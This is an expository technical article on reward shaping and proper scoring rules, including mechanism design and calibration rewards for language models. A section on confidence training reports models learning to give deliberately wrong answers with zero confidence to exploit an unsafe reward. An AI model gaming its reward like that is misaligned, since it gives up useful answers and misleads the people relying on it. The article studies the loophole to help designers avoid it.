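The plain bonus of 5 fails this test. An agent starting from A gets a total bonus of 0 if it stops, 5 if it goes and finishes, and 26.3 if it loops. A designer could keep the bonus and make it safe by adding 26.3 to the reward for stopping and 23.7 to the reward for finishing. Every plan would then gain 26.3, so going and finishing would again be the best.

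Jenner and colleagues compare potential shaping to gravity. The energy needed to carry a rock up a hill depends on the heights of the start and the end, not on the path between them, and physicists call such forces *conservative*. The comparison led them to a stronger version of the 1999 converse, which says that potential shaping is the only safe term. The 1999 proof assumes that any state might lead to any other, but a designer often knows that some moves are impossible. For example, a designer who doesn't know where the walls in a grid are still knows that the agent can't jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues prove that the converse still holds if, whenever a state might lead to either of two next states, the agent might have separate actions for reaching them.

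Bahrpeyma warns that the converse does not mean every useful shaping term must come from a potential. A bonus of 0.4 for reaching B does not come from a potential, yet it leaves the best policy in the example unchanged, because looping is then worth 2.1 and finishing is worth 2.2. The designer has to know the rewards and transitions to be sure that the best policy stays the same.

### Changes that are safe in a known environment

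The simplest change is *positive scaling*, which a designer can use without knowing the environment. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles every return, so the best policy stays the best. A designer who knows the environment can make many more changes that keep the best policy the same.

The second change, *S′-redistribution*, applies when an action has more than one possible result. Suppose that finishing takes the agent through a left or a right exit with equal probability, and the reward is 2 in both cases. Changing the reward to 5 at the left exit and −1 at the right exit leaves the expected reward at 2, so no Q-value changes. Formally, the old and new rewards must have the same average over next states for every state and action. Whether they do depends on the transition probabilities. If the left exit became nine times as likely as the right one, the new reward for finishing would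 average 4.4 instead of 2. Impossible transitions have a probability of zero, so their rewards can take any value.

A reward can also change freely on transitions that the agent can never reach. Suppose a state C has an action leading to B, but no action leads to C and no run starts there. The rewards for actions in C then have no effect on what the agent does. They could still affect its policy, because a policy covers every state, including those that never occur. Skalse and colleagues therefore treat these changes as neutral for an agent's observed behaviour but not for the full policy.

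All the changes that keep the same optimal actions in every state have a common description, which Skalse and colleagues call *optimality-preserving transformations*. A new reward R₂ belongs to this class if there is some function Ψ of states for which

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality exactly when a was optimal in s under the old reward. The letter E stands for the average over possible next states.

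The designer picks any number Ψ(s) for each state as its new optimal value, then sets the rewards so that every action that was optimal before achieves this value and every other action achieves less. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the class in the same way, with the designer choosing any value function and then any rewards that are consistent with it and keep the same best actions.

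For the agent in the example, the designer might choose Ψ(A) = 4 and Ψ(B) = 10, with 0 for the end of the run. The optimal actions were go and finish, and they must achieve these values exactly, so finishing earns 10 and going earns 4 − 0.9 × 10 = −5. Stopping has to earn less than 4, so it can keep its reward of 1. Going back has to earn less than 10 − 0.9 × 4 = 6.4, so a reward of 6 is allowed.

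| Plan | Original return | New return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 1 | 1 |
| Go and finish | **1.8** | **4** |
| Loop for ever | 0 | 2.1 |

The new rewards are very different from the old ones, and going back now earns 6 instead of 0, but the best policy is still to go and finish.

To use this class directly, a designer has to know which actions are optimal, and would then have little need for reinforcement learning. Some recent methods use the learner's own estimates instead. Bahrpeyma describes how *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) applies the idea to *intrinsic motivation*, or bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states. The learner estimates values for the task reward and the bonus separately. It then corrects the bonus whenever the bonus would make an action that looks worse for the task appear best, or would break a tie between the best actions. The method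 does not need a potential, but its guarantee assumes that the algorithm eventually settles on a stable policy, and its corrections rely on estimates that may be wrong early in training.

Another approach is to give exploration bonuses and subtract them later in the run. The amount subtracted must be larger than the bonus to make up for discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 5 requires subtracting 5 / 0.9 ≈ 5.56 one step later, or 5 / 0.81 ≈ 6.17 two steps later. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proves that the potential can depend on variables other than the current state, such as how often the agent has visited it, as long as the terms left over at the end of the run don't depend on the agent's actions.

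### Which changes keep the whole ranking

The change in the last example keeps the best plan but reverses the order of the other two, making stopping worse than looping. As the first section explained, this matters for agents that do not find the best policy.

Potential shaping keeps the order of all policies, as Skalse and Abate note, because it subtracts the same amount from every expected return. S′-redistribution leaves expected returns unchanged, and scaling multiplies them all by a positive number c. If a designer makes all three changes, a policy's new expected return is c times the old one, minus the average of Φ over starting states. The ranking stays the same because c and this average are the same for every policy.

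According to the result from *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* described in the first section, no other changes keep the whole ranking, except changes to unreachable transitions. This ranking includes policies that act at random. For example, raising the reward for stopping from 1 to 1.5 keeps the three plans in the same order, with returns of 1.8, 1.5 and 0, but it changes where some random policies rank. An agent that always leaves A for B, but finishes only a quarter of the time when it is there, has an expected return of about 1.15, which is better than stopping under the original reward and worse under the new one. Random policies can have any return between those of the plans, so a change has to preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between the plans' returns as well as their order.

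| Change | Safe in every environment? | Keeps the best policy? | Keeps the whole ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Yes, for a given γ | Yes | Yes |
| Positive scaling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S′-redistribution | No, depends on the transition probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Any change on unreachable transitions | No, depends on what the agent can reach | Yes, wherever the agent can go | Yes, for returns from the start |
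| Other optimality-preserving transformations | No, depends on the transitions and the original reward | Yes | No |

### Conditions that are easy to miss

Potential shaping is only safe if its terms really do cancel, and there are several ways for an implementation to break the cancellation.

**The discount factor must match.** Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, stress that the γ in the shaping term must be the one the agent uses to discount its rewards. Parr notes that people sometimes leave γ out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With Φ(B) = 5, the agent then receives 5 instead of 4.5 for going to B. Finishing is worth 5 − 0.9 × 3 = 2.3, but looping gains 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 on every round, for a total of 0.5 / 0.19 ≈ 2.6, so looping is the best policy again. Leaving out γ has the same effect as adding a plain bonus of 0.5 for reaching B, which is just over the threshold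 of 0.42.

**The potential must be zero where a run ends.** If a run ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the sum, and the agent's actions can affect both N and the final state s_N. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is more than 10/99, or about 0.1.

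Giving every ending the same potential isn't enough either, because the agent can still choose when to end the run. In the A–B example, suppose both endings have a potential of 10, while A and B have 0. Stopping is then worth 1 + 9 = 10, and going to B and finishing is worth 0.9 × (2 + 9) = 9.9, so the agent should now stop at once. A constant bonus of 1 per step also fails, because it is the same as a potential of −10 in every state, including the end. With that bonus, looping is worth 10 and finishing is worth only 3.7.

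A designer may be reluctant to set the final potential to zero because the reward for succeeding can then look wrong, as in the first table, where the reward for finishing is −3. Grześ shows that an earlier proposal, to drop the shaping term from the last move, only shifts the problem to the state before the goal. If Φ(B) were −5, for example, an agent would lose 4.5 on entering B and never recover it. Finishing would then be worth 1.8 − 4.5 = −2.7, so stopping would be better.

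**A time limit also ends a run.** Many training programs cut off each run after a fixed number of steps. Grześ points out that whichever state the run stops in counts as a final state. With Φ(B) = 5 and a limit of three steps, an agent can go to B, return to A and go to B again just before the cut-off. It gets nothing from the original reward, but the potential adds 0.9³ × 5 ≈ 3.6 to its return, which is twice the return from finishing. Setting the potential to zero for the last state of that run fixes this. The same state can keep its usual potential at other times.

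The size of this error depends on the step limit and the discount factor. After 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.9, almost none of the final potential is left, but with no discounting all of it remains. Grześ's rule also assumes that the learner counts no reward after the cut-off. Some learners instead add an estimate of what the agent would have earned if the run had continued. They don't treat the cut-off as the end of the run, so the last state should keep its usual potential.

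**A potential can change during training, but each visit to a state needs a single value.** Designers often want to update the potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the potential doesn't have to converge before the agent can, contrary to what some researchers had believed, provided that the shaping term is γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in the two states. The potential added when the agent enters a state is then the same one subtracted when it leaves, so the two still cancel in the discounted sum. They also tested agents with random potentials that never stopped changing.

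The time at which Φ is evaluated matters. Suppose the agent arrives in B when Φ(B) is 5, and the designer raises Φ(B) to 8 before the agent leaves. If the shaping term subtracts 8 when the agent leaves, finishing is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (2 − 8) = −0.9, and stopping would have been better. If it subtracts 5, the return is 1.8 as before.

This mistake is easy to make with a *replay buffer*, a store of past moves from which the agent learns repeatedly. Bahrpeyma explains that the cancellation breaks if a stored move's arrival state gets an updated potential but its departure state does not. Updating both gives ordinary potential shaping with the latest potential, which keeps the best policy the same, although the learner has to keep adjusting to new rewards. Bahrpeyma also cautions that if the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the proof covers a larger problem in which those estimates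 are part of the state, and does not automatically apply to the original problem.

When several agents learn together, the guarantee is weaker. Shaping keeps the same *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. There may be more than one equilibrium, and Devlin and Kudenko note that shaping can affect which one the agents reach.

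**The potential should not depend on the action.** Some methods use a potential Φ(s, a) to give hints about particular actions, not just states. Each Q-value then falls by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state. If going from A has a potential of 1 and every other action has 0, the Q-value of going falls from 1.8 to 0.8, below the 1 for stopping. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* notes that such potentials must be removed from the final Q-values to guarantee the same policy, so here the agent has to add the 1 back before it compares the two actions.

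## Are the two freedoms the same thing?

Adding an outcome-only term to a forecaster's score is a special case of changing an agent's reward without changing its incentives. It combines potential shaping with S′-redistribution. Some other changes to an agent's reward also preserve its incentives but have no counterpart in a score.

### Forecasting as a one-step decision process

Let each state be a belief p, the forecaster's probability of rain, and let the action be the report r. The next state is the outcome x, which is rain with probability p and dry weather otherwise, and the run then ends. The reward is the score S(r, x). The report does not affect the transition probabilities.

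Now add h(x) to the score. In state p its expected value is c(p) = p·h(1) + (1 − p)·h(0), whatever the report. The term splits into two parts:

h(x) = [h(x) − c(p)] + c(p).

The part in brackets averages zero in state p, so adding it is an S′-redistribution. The other part, c(p), is potential shaping with Φ(p) = −c(p) and a potential of 0 at the end of the run, because γ × 0 − Φ(p) = c(p).

Here are the two parts for h(1) = 5 and h(0) = −2:

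| | Belief 0.7 | Belief 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the bonus, c(p) | 2.9 | −0.6 |
| Potential, Φ(p) | −2.9 | 0.6 |
| Part in brackets, rain | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Part in brackets, dry | −4.9 | −1.4 |

In both columns, the average and the part in brackets add up to 5 for rain and −2 for dry weather.

This derivation needs rewards that depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate point out that some earlier analyses of inferring rewards from behaviour miss structure because they let the reward depend only on the state, or on the state and action. In such a model, the rain bonus would appear only as its average, c(p).

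Reinforcement learning also uses potentials that are averages over a belief. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) considers agents that are unsure which stage of a task they have reached. It gives each stage a potential and defines a belief's potential as the average of these, weighted by the probability of each stage. The formula for Φ(p) is the same, with −h(x) as the potential of outcome x.

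### Why only outcome-only terms work for every belief

The earlier proof that only outcome-only terms preserve the loss from every misreport assumed a smooth rule. A more direct proof does not need that assumption. Suppose the organiser adds some amount D(r, x) to the score, and this preserves the difference in expected score between every two reports, for every belief. Take any two reports r and r′, and let

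a = D(r, 1) − D(r′, 1) and b = D(r, 0) − D(r′, 0).

The change alters the difference between the two expected scores by p·a + (1 − p)·b, which must be zero for every p. Setting p = 1 gives a = 0, and setting p = 0 gives b = 0. So D(r, x) is the same for every report r and is therefore an outcome-only term. The proof also works without forecasters who are certain, because an expression that is linear in p and zero at two different values of p is zero everywhere.

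A change to the score can keep honest reporting optimal for one belief but not for others. Suppose the organiser adds 3r to the quadratic score when it rains and subtracts 7r when it is dry. For a forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain, the expected change is 0.7 × 3r − 0.3 × 7r = 0, so honesty is still best. But a forecaster who believes in a 50% chance now does best by reporting 0, and one who believes in an 80% chance does best by reporting 1. In the decision process, this change is an S′-redistribution in the state 0.7 but not in the others.

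The organiser also can't use most potentials, because the belief is private. In an ordinary decision process, a designer could use Φ(p) = −p² and pay the agent p² in state p. If an organiser who sees only the report paid r² instead, the quadratic score would become 2r if it rains and 1 if it is dry, so anyone who thinks rain is possible should report 1. The expected value of a payment that depends only on the outcome is always a straight line in p, so the organiser can only use potentials of this form.

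### A table of counterparts

The last column uses the quadratic rule with a belief of 0.7 and a report of 0.5. The added term is again 5 for rain and −2 for dry weather.

| Forecaster | Agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, S̄(r, p) | Optimal Q-value, Q(s, a) | 0.75 |
| Honest expected score, G(p) | Optimal value, V(s) | 0.79 |
| Loss from misreporting, d(p, r) | Negative advantage, −A(s, a) | 0.04 |
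| Straight line added to G, c(p) | Negative potential, −Φ(s) | 2.9 |
| Canonical score | Canonical reward | 1 − 4(r − x)² |

A Q-value normally includes rewards from later steps. The forecaster's run ends after one step, so its Q-value is just its expected score.

Honesty is optimal under a proper rule, so the honest score G(p) is the optimal value, the best the forecaster can achieve in state p.

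**Loss and advantage.** Subtracting the optimal value from the Q-value gives 0.75 − 0.79 = −0.04. The added term raises both numbers by 2.9, so the difference stays the same.

The term raises the honest expected score by the straight line c(p), just as potential shaping lowers the optimal value by Φ(s). Any curve G can be split into a straight line and a remainder in many ways, so the "linear part" of G is a convention. The same is true of the potential in a reward.

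A canonical form picks one reward or scoring rule from each set that gives the same incentives. For rewards, using the optimal values as the potential makes the optimal value zero in every state, so each action's expected reward equals its advantage. For scoring rules, an organiser can only add a straight line to G. A line has two free numbers, so the organiser can make G zero at any two beliefs but usually not at all of them. The first step of the canonical form for scoring rules makes G zero at the beliefs 0 and 1.

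### Where the likeness ends

An outcome-only term works for every belief because changes in one of its two parts offset changes in the other. In the first table, the potential and the redistribution both change with the belief, but the payments stay at 5 and −2. An S′-redistribution in an agent's reward has no potential to offset it when the transition probabilities change, so it is safe only for the probabilities it was designed for.

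Agents also choose which states they reach. Suppose a forecaster picks a town and then forecasts its weather. The chance of rain is 10% in a desert town and 50% in a coastal town, and everyone knows this. The organiser pays a bonus of 2 if it rains, and there is no discounting.

| Town | Honest expected score | With the rain bonus | With the bonus and an entry fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | **0.91** | 1.11 | **0.91** |
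| Coast | 0.75 | **1.75** | 0.75 |

The bonus does not affect the best report in either town, but it makes the coast the better town to choose. The organiser can cancel this advantage by charging an entry fee equal to each town's expected bonus, which is 0.2 in the desert and 1 on the coast. This fee is the shaping term for entering the town.

### Payments in mechanism design

*Mechanism design* is the part of economics that studies rules for people with private information, such as auctions and public votes. The field has a similar freedom. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considers a company whose managers may gain by sending false information to its head. One of his solutions is to pay each manager a fixed salary plus a share of the company's total profit. In his model, any positive share and any salary give the right incentives, but everyone loses when one manager performs badly.

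A town's decision about a playground illustrates the payments now named after Groves. Ana values the playground at 30, Ben at −20 and Cleo at −5. The town builds it if the reported values add up to more than zero. The true values add up to 5, but Ben could stop the project by reporting −40.

To prevent this, the town pays Ben the sum of his neighbours' reported values, 30 − 5 = 25, if it builds, and nothing if it doesn't. It can also add any amount k that depends only on the neighbours' reports.

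| Ben's report | Decision | Ben's own value | Payment | Ben's total | Total with k = −25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (honest) | Build | −20 | 25 | **5** | **−20** |
| −40 | Don't build | 0 | 0 | 0 | −25 |

Apart from k, Ben's total is now the same as the total for all three neighbours. The town makes the decision that maximises this total according to the reports, so Ben does best by reporting his true value. Setting k = −25 saves the town money without changing Ben's incentives, because the town no longer pays Ben when it builds, and Ben would pay 25 if he blocked the project.

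Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, writes the general payment to person i as

yᵢ = (sum of the others' reported values for the chosen option) + kᵢ(the others' reports),

where kᵢ can be any function. It plays the same role as the average score of the other forecasters in a competitive scoring rule. Unlike the weather, however, the town's decision depends on Ben's report. A bonus of 10 for Ben if the town does *not* build would make a report of −40 worth 10, which is more than the 5 he gets for honesty.

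Maskin also describes a result by Radner and Williams in which a person's benefit includes an amount that depends on everyone's private information, including their own. If this amount does not depend on the decision, it does not change the person's incentives, because a false report cannot change the true information. Similarly, c(p) depends on the forecaster's belief but not on the report.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved a converse, that if the decision always maximises the total value, only Groves payments make honesty the best choice whatever the others report. Maskin explains why this holds for decisions that vary smoothly, such as the size of the playground. A tiny change from the honest report must have no first-order effect on the person's total, which fixes how fast the payment changes with that person's report. Any two suitable payment rules therefore differ only by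 an amount that does not depend on that person's report.

Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proves that the converse holds whenever the possible valuations form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible. It can fail if there are gaps between the possible values. Suppose Ben's value can only be −20 or −40, and the town pays him an extra 3 for reporting −40. With a value of −20, he gets 5 from honesty and 3 from lying. With a value of −40, he gets 3 from honesty and −15 from lying. He is therefore still honest in both cases. But if his value could also be −24, he would lie when it was, because he would get only 1 from honesty and 3 from reporting −40.

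### Auctions and the free constant

The free amount in an auction is simpler. In the single-object auctions that Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, studied, the seller does not know how much the buyers are willing to pay. Hold the other bids fixed, and let f(t) be a buyer's chance of getting the object after reporting a value of t. Honest reporting is optimal exactly when f never decreases and the payment is

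t·f(t) − ∫₀ᵗ f(z) dz + p₀,

where p₀ is any constant. For example, if the highest rival bid is 6 and the highest bidder wins, a buyer who reports 10 pays 10 − (10 − 6) + p₀ = 6 + p₀. A buyer who reports 4 pays only p₀. The constant is an entry fee, or a gift if it is negative. It does not affect the best bid, although a large fee could keep a buyer away if taking part is optional.

### One theorem for scores and auctions

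Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, observe that research on scoring rules and on mechanisms had developed almost independently, even though both fields kept proving similar theorems about convex functions. They derive the results from a single theorem. A person has private information t, called their *type*, and reports t′. The payoff A(t′, t) must be a straight-line function of t for each fixed report. Honesty is then optimal exactly when there is a convex curve G such that

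A(t′, t) = G(t′) + d(t′)·(t − t′),

where d(t′) is the slope of a line that touches the curve at t′ and never goes above it.

The tangent-line proof for scoring rules carries over, because nothing in it requires t to be a probability.

| | Forecaster | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Type, t | Belief that it will rain | Value of the object |
| Payoff, A(t′, t) | t·S(t′, 1) + (1 − t)·S(t′, 0) | t·f(t′) − payment |
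| Slope, d(t′) | S(t′, 1) − S(t′, 0) | Chance of getting the object, f(t′) |
| Curve, G(t) | Honest expected score | Honest buyer's expected gain |

In the auction with a rival bid of 6 and no entry fee, G is zero up to t = 6 and then rises with a slope of 1. *Preliminary notes on auction design* finds the same geometry in Myerson's original paper, where one inequality means that these lines never rise above the curve.

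The table also shows why a forecaster's score has two free numbers, h(1) and h(0), while an auction payment has only one. Adding a straight line to G preserves honesty in both cases. In an auction, though, the slope of the curve is the chance of getting the object, so tilting the curve would be like giving every buyer an extra chance of winning that does not depend on their bid. Myerson's formula holds the chances fixed, so only the height of the curve is free.

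G can take more values when there are gaps between the possible types. Frongillo and Kash give an example with types 0, 1 and 2 and slopes of 0, 1 and 2. If G(0) = 0, then G(1) can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and G(2) from 1 to 3. If every type between 0 and 2 were possible, with a slope equal to the type, G(t) would have to be t²/2, so G(1) would be 0.5 and G(2) would be 2.

However, gaps between the possible beliefs do not create new kinds of proper scoring rule. Frongillo and Kash prove that if a rule is proper for forecasters whose beliefs are all whole percentages, it can be extended to a proper rule that also covers every belief in between. Part of their proof adapts a technique Archer and Kleinberg developed for mechanisms.

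Swapping the roles of probabilities and payoffs turns a scoring rule into a mechanism. Under a scoring rule, a forecaster has private probabilities, and the organiser sets a payoff for each outcome. In the matching mechanism, a person has a private value for each option, and the organiser sets each option's probability. The logarithmic rule becomes a lottery in which each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value, the formula for a noisily rational policy with β = 1. If two options have values of 1 and 0, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Adding 10 to both values changes neither the probabilities nor the price of the lottery.

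## When does an outcome-only term change behaviour after all?

The proof that outcome-only terms are harmless assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome and cares only about the expected payment. A weather forecaster who earns a small sum for each forecast nearly meets both conditions. A language model that answers a question and then states its confidence in the answer does not meet the first. The outcome is whether the answer is right, and the model can change that by giving a different answer.

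### Choosing the answer as well as the confidence

Let c be the stated confidence, and let x be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the reward is just the Brier score, −(c − x)², and the answer most likely to be right has a 0.6 chance of being right. The best confidence for that answer is 0.6, which gives an expected reward of 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × (−0.36) = −0.24. But a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, the highest possible reward. The model therefore does best by giving a useless answer, even though honest confidence is still best for any given answer.

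Adding 1 for a correct answer removes the incentive to give a deliberately wrong one. This term depends only on the outcome, with h(1) = 1 and h(0) = 0, so it leaves the best confidence for a given answer unchanged, but it changes which answer is best. If an answer has probability p of being right, the term raises the expected reward for honest confidence from −p(1 − p) to p − p(1 − p) = p². The answer most likely to be right, with p = 0.6, is now worth 0.36, while the deliberately wrong one is still worth 0.

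A learner choosing an answer is like the forecaster in the previous section who picked a town before forecasting its weather. Each answer has its own chance p of being correct, as each town has its own chance of rain. Under the Brier score alone, the expected reward for an honest forecast, G(p), is a U-shaped curve, so the most predictable answers earn the most, including those that are sure to be wrong. The outcome-only term adds a straight line to this curve. If the line rises steeply enough, the total never falls as p increases, so an answer that is more likely to be correct never earns less.

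The slope of G at c is the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one, both given with confidence c. G is convex, so its slope is smallest at c = 0. A designer therefore only has to check that, as the confidence approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any smooth proper rule, including rules in which the bonus for a right answer varies with the confidence.

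Suppose the designer gives the Brier penalty a weight of k, so that a right answer with stated confidence c earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc². If k is above 1, a right answer at c = 0 earns 1 − k, which is less than the 0 earned by a wrong one. The model then does better by answering wrongly on purpose, with c = 0, than by making an honest attempt whenever its chance p of being right is below 1 − 1/k. With k = 2, for example, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. A model with a 40% chance of being right expects −0.08 from its best answer and 0 from a deliberately wrong one.

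The logarithmic score fails for every weight k. A right answer earns 1 + k·ln c, which falls without limit as c approaches 0, while a wrong answer with confidence near 0 earns almost nothing. With k = 1, a wrong answer is the better choice whenever p is below about 0.65. A smaller k shrinks this range but never removes it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that the score fails for k = 1 and shows that a large enough bonus for correctness makes any *bounded* proper rule safe. A designer can bound the logarithmic score by restricting the allowed confidence values. Tan and colleagues calculate that a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, is safe for probabilities above 1/203.

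Rules that are equivalent for a weather forecaster are therefore not equivalent here. The canonical form of the quadratic rule, 1 − 4(c − x)², is a multiple of the Brier score plus a constant. At a confidence of 0, it gives −3 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so it also favours answers that are sure to be wrong.

### Tests on language models

Damani and colleagues call their method *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. This is the k = 1 rule above. They used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and compared it with the same model trained on correctness alone.

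One set of training questions came from HotpotQA, in which the model has to combine facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of these from two thirds of the 20,000 examples, which made many questions hard to answer with certainty. Another set contained 15,000 mathematics problems. The researchers measured *expected calibration error* by sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

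| Test questions | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six other datasets, after training on HotpotQA | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as a model that is right 63% of the time and always reports 100% confidence. RLCR almost eliminated this error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of only 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

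Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, with a large error of 0.21. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, the RLCR model often gave incompatible answers with confidences that added up to more than 1. The theorem shows which answers and confidences earn the most reward in training, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will accurately estimate its chances of being right outside training.

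Tan and colleagues tested what happens when the reward is unsafe. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, on four datasets. One was a version of HotpotQA with two sources removed at random, which makes a question harder if either source was relevant. Here are some of the accuracies after training:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath-103K, hard | BigMath, hard |
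|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness and logarithmic, k = 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

With the Brier score alone, the model almost never answered correctly. With k = 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only model. The k = 2 results on HotpotQA fit the threshold of 0.5. Accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, so the model was giving up mainly where it had a poor chance of being right. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

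The theory does not predict the size of the effect. With k = 2, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty on DeepMath-103K but hardly changed on BigMath, even though both are sets of mathematics problems and the incentive was the same. Tan and colleagues leave open when a model will learn to exploit the loophole. A designer who sees no loss of accuracy with an unsafe reward therefore can't conclude that the reward will work on other data.

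### Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA, a factual test. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

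Two obvious remedies are equivalent. The first is to give credit t for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with probability p of being right should then answer only if p is greater than t. The second is to give 1 for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and to subtract a penalty L for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from all three scores in the first test and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. So a penalty of L has the same effect as a credit of t = L/(1 + L), and a penalty of 3 is equivalent to a credit of 0.75. The subtraction doesn't change when the model should answer, because it applies to abstaining as well. Subtracting t only from right and wrong answers would make the model abstain more often.

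Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to the stakes. In a case study, they tested a simple way to avoid errors by having four leading models of the time answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer judged on accuracy alone would have had a reason not to use this method.

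RLCR can be seen as a weighted average of many such tests, one for every threshold t between 0 and 1, each with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that states a confidence of c answers in every test with a threshold below c and abstains in the rest. If the test with threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², which is the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that other weights give other safe rewards. The weights play the same role as in Schervish's formula, where each user of a forecast acts at their own threshold.

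### Forecasts that influence events

A forecaster can also influence the outcome through the forecast itself. If a newspaper predicts a bank run, some of its readers may withdraw their money. Researchers call such predictions *performative*.

Let q(r) be the chance of a bank run after the forecaster reports r. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, define an honest forecast as one that is still accurate after publication, so that q(r) = r. They call this a *fixed point*, and there may be several. In their bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points.

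For a smooth proper rule, the expected score is the height at q of the tangent at r, G(r) + (q − r)·G′(r). If the forecaster takes the effect on q into account, the best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

r − q = q′(r)·G′(r)/G″(r).

The left side is the error in the forecast. It is zero if the forecast has no influence (q′(r) = 0) or if G is flat at r. An outcome-only term changes the slope G′ but not the curvature G″, so it changes the error.

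Suppose an honest forecast would be 70%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of a run by 0.2 percentage points. This is a case of the "drift" model from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022). The table shows the best report under the quadratic rule with different outcome-only terms.

| Extra payment if there is a run | Best report | Actual chance of a run |
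|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 71% |
| 1 | 93% | 75% |
| −0.4 | 70% | 70% |

Even with no bonus or penalty, the forecaster exaggerates, because a more predictable event gives a higher score. A bonus of 1 for a run makes the exaggeration much worse. A penalty of 0.4 for a run makes the forecaster report honestly, but only because it makes G flat at exactly 70%, the honest forecast. If the honest forecast were 60%, the same penalty would lead to a report of about 57%.

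Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this kind of luck is rare. If the influence function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, there is zero probability that the best report is both honest and strictly between the extremes. They also prove that, for the quadratic rule and two outcomes, the error is at most the strength of the influence times the distance between the report and 50%. The error in the first row of the table equals this maximum (0.2 × 26.7 = 5.3 percentage points). In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random influence functions, the average distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

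For two outcomes, the organiser can make the error as small as they like by switching to a scoring rule with G(r) = e^{Kr} and a large K, because G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere. But the penalties for misreporting under this rule vary enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying a forecaster millions of dollars near two thirds and a few cents near one half, and prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has penalties that vary exponentially. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all influence functions of a given strength.

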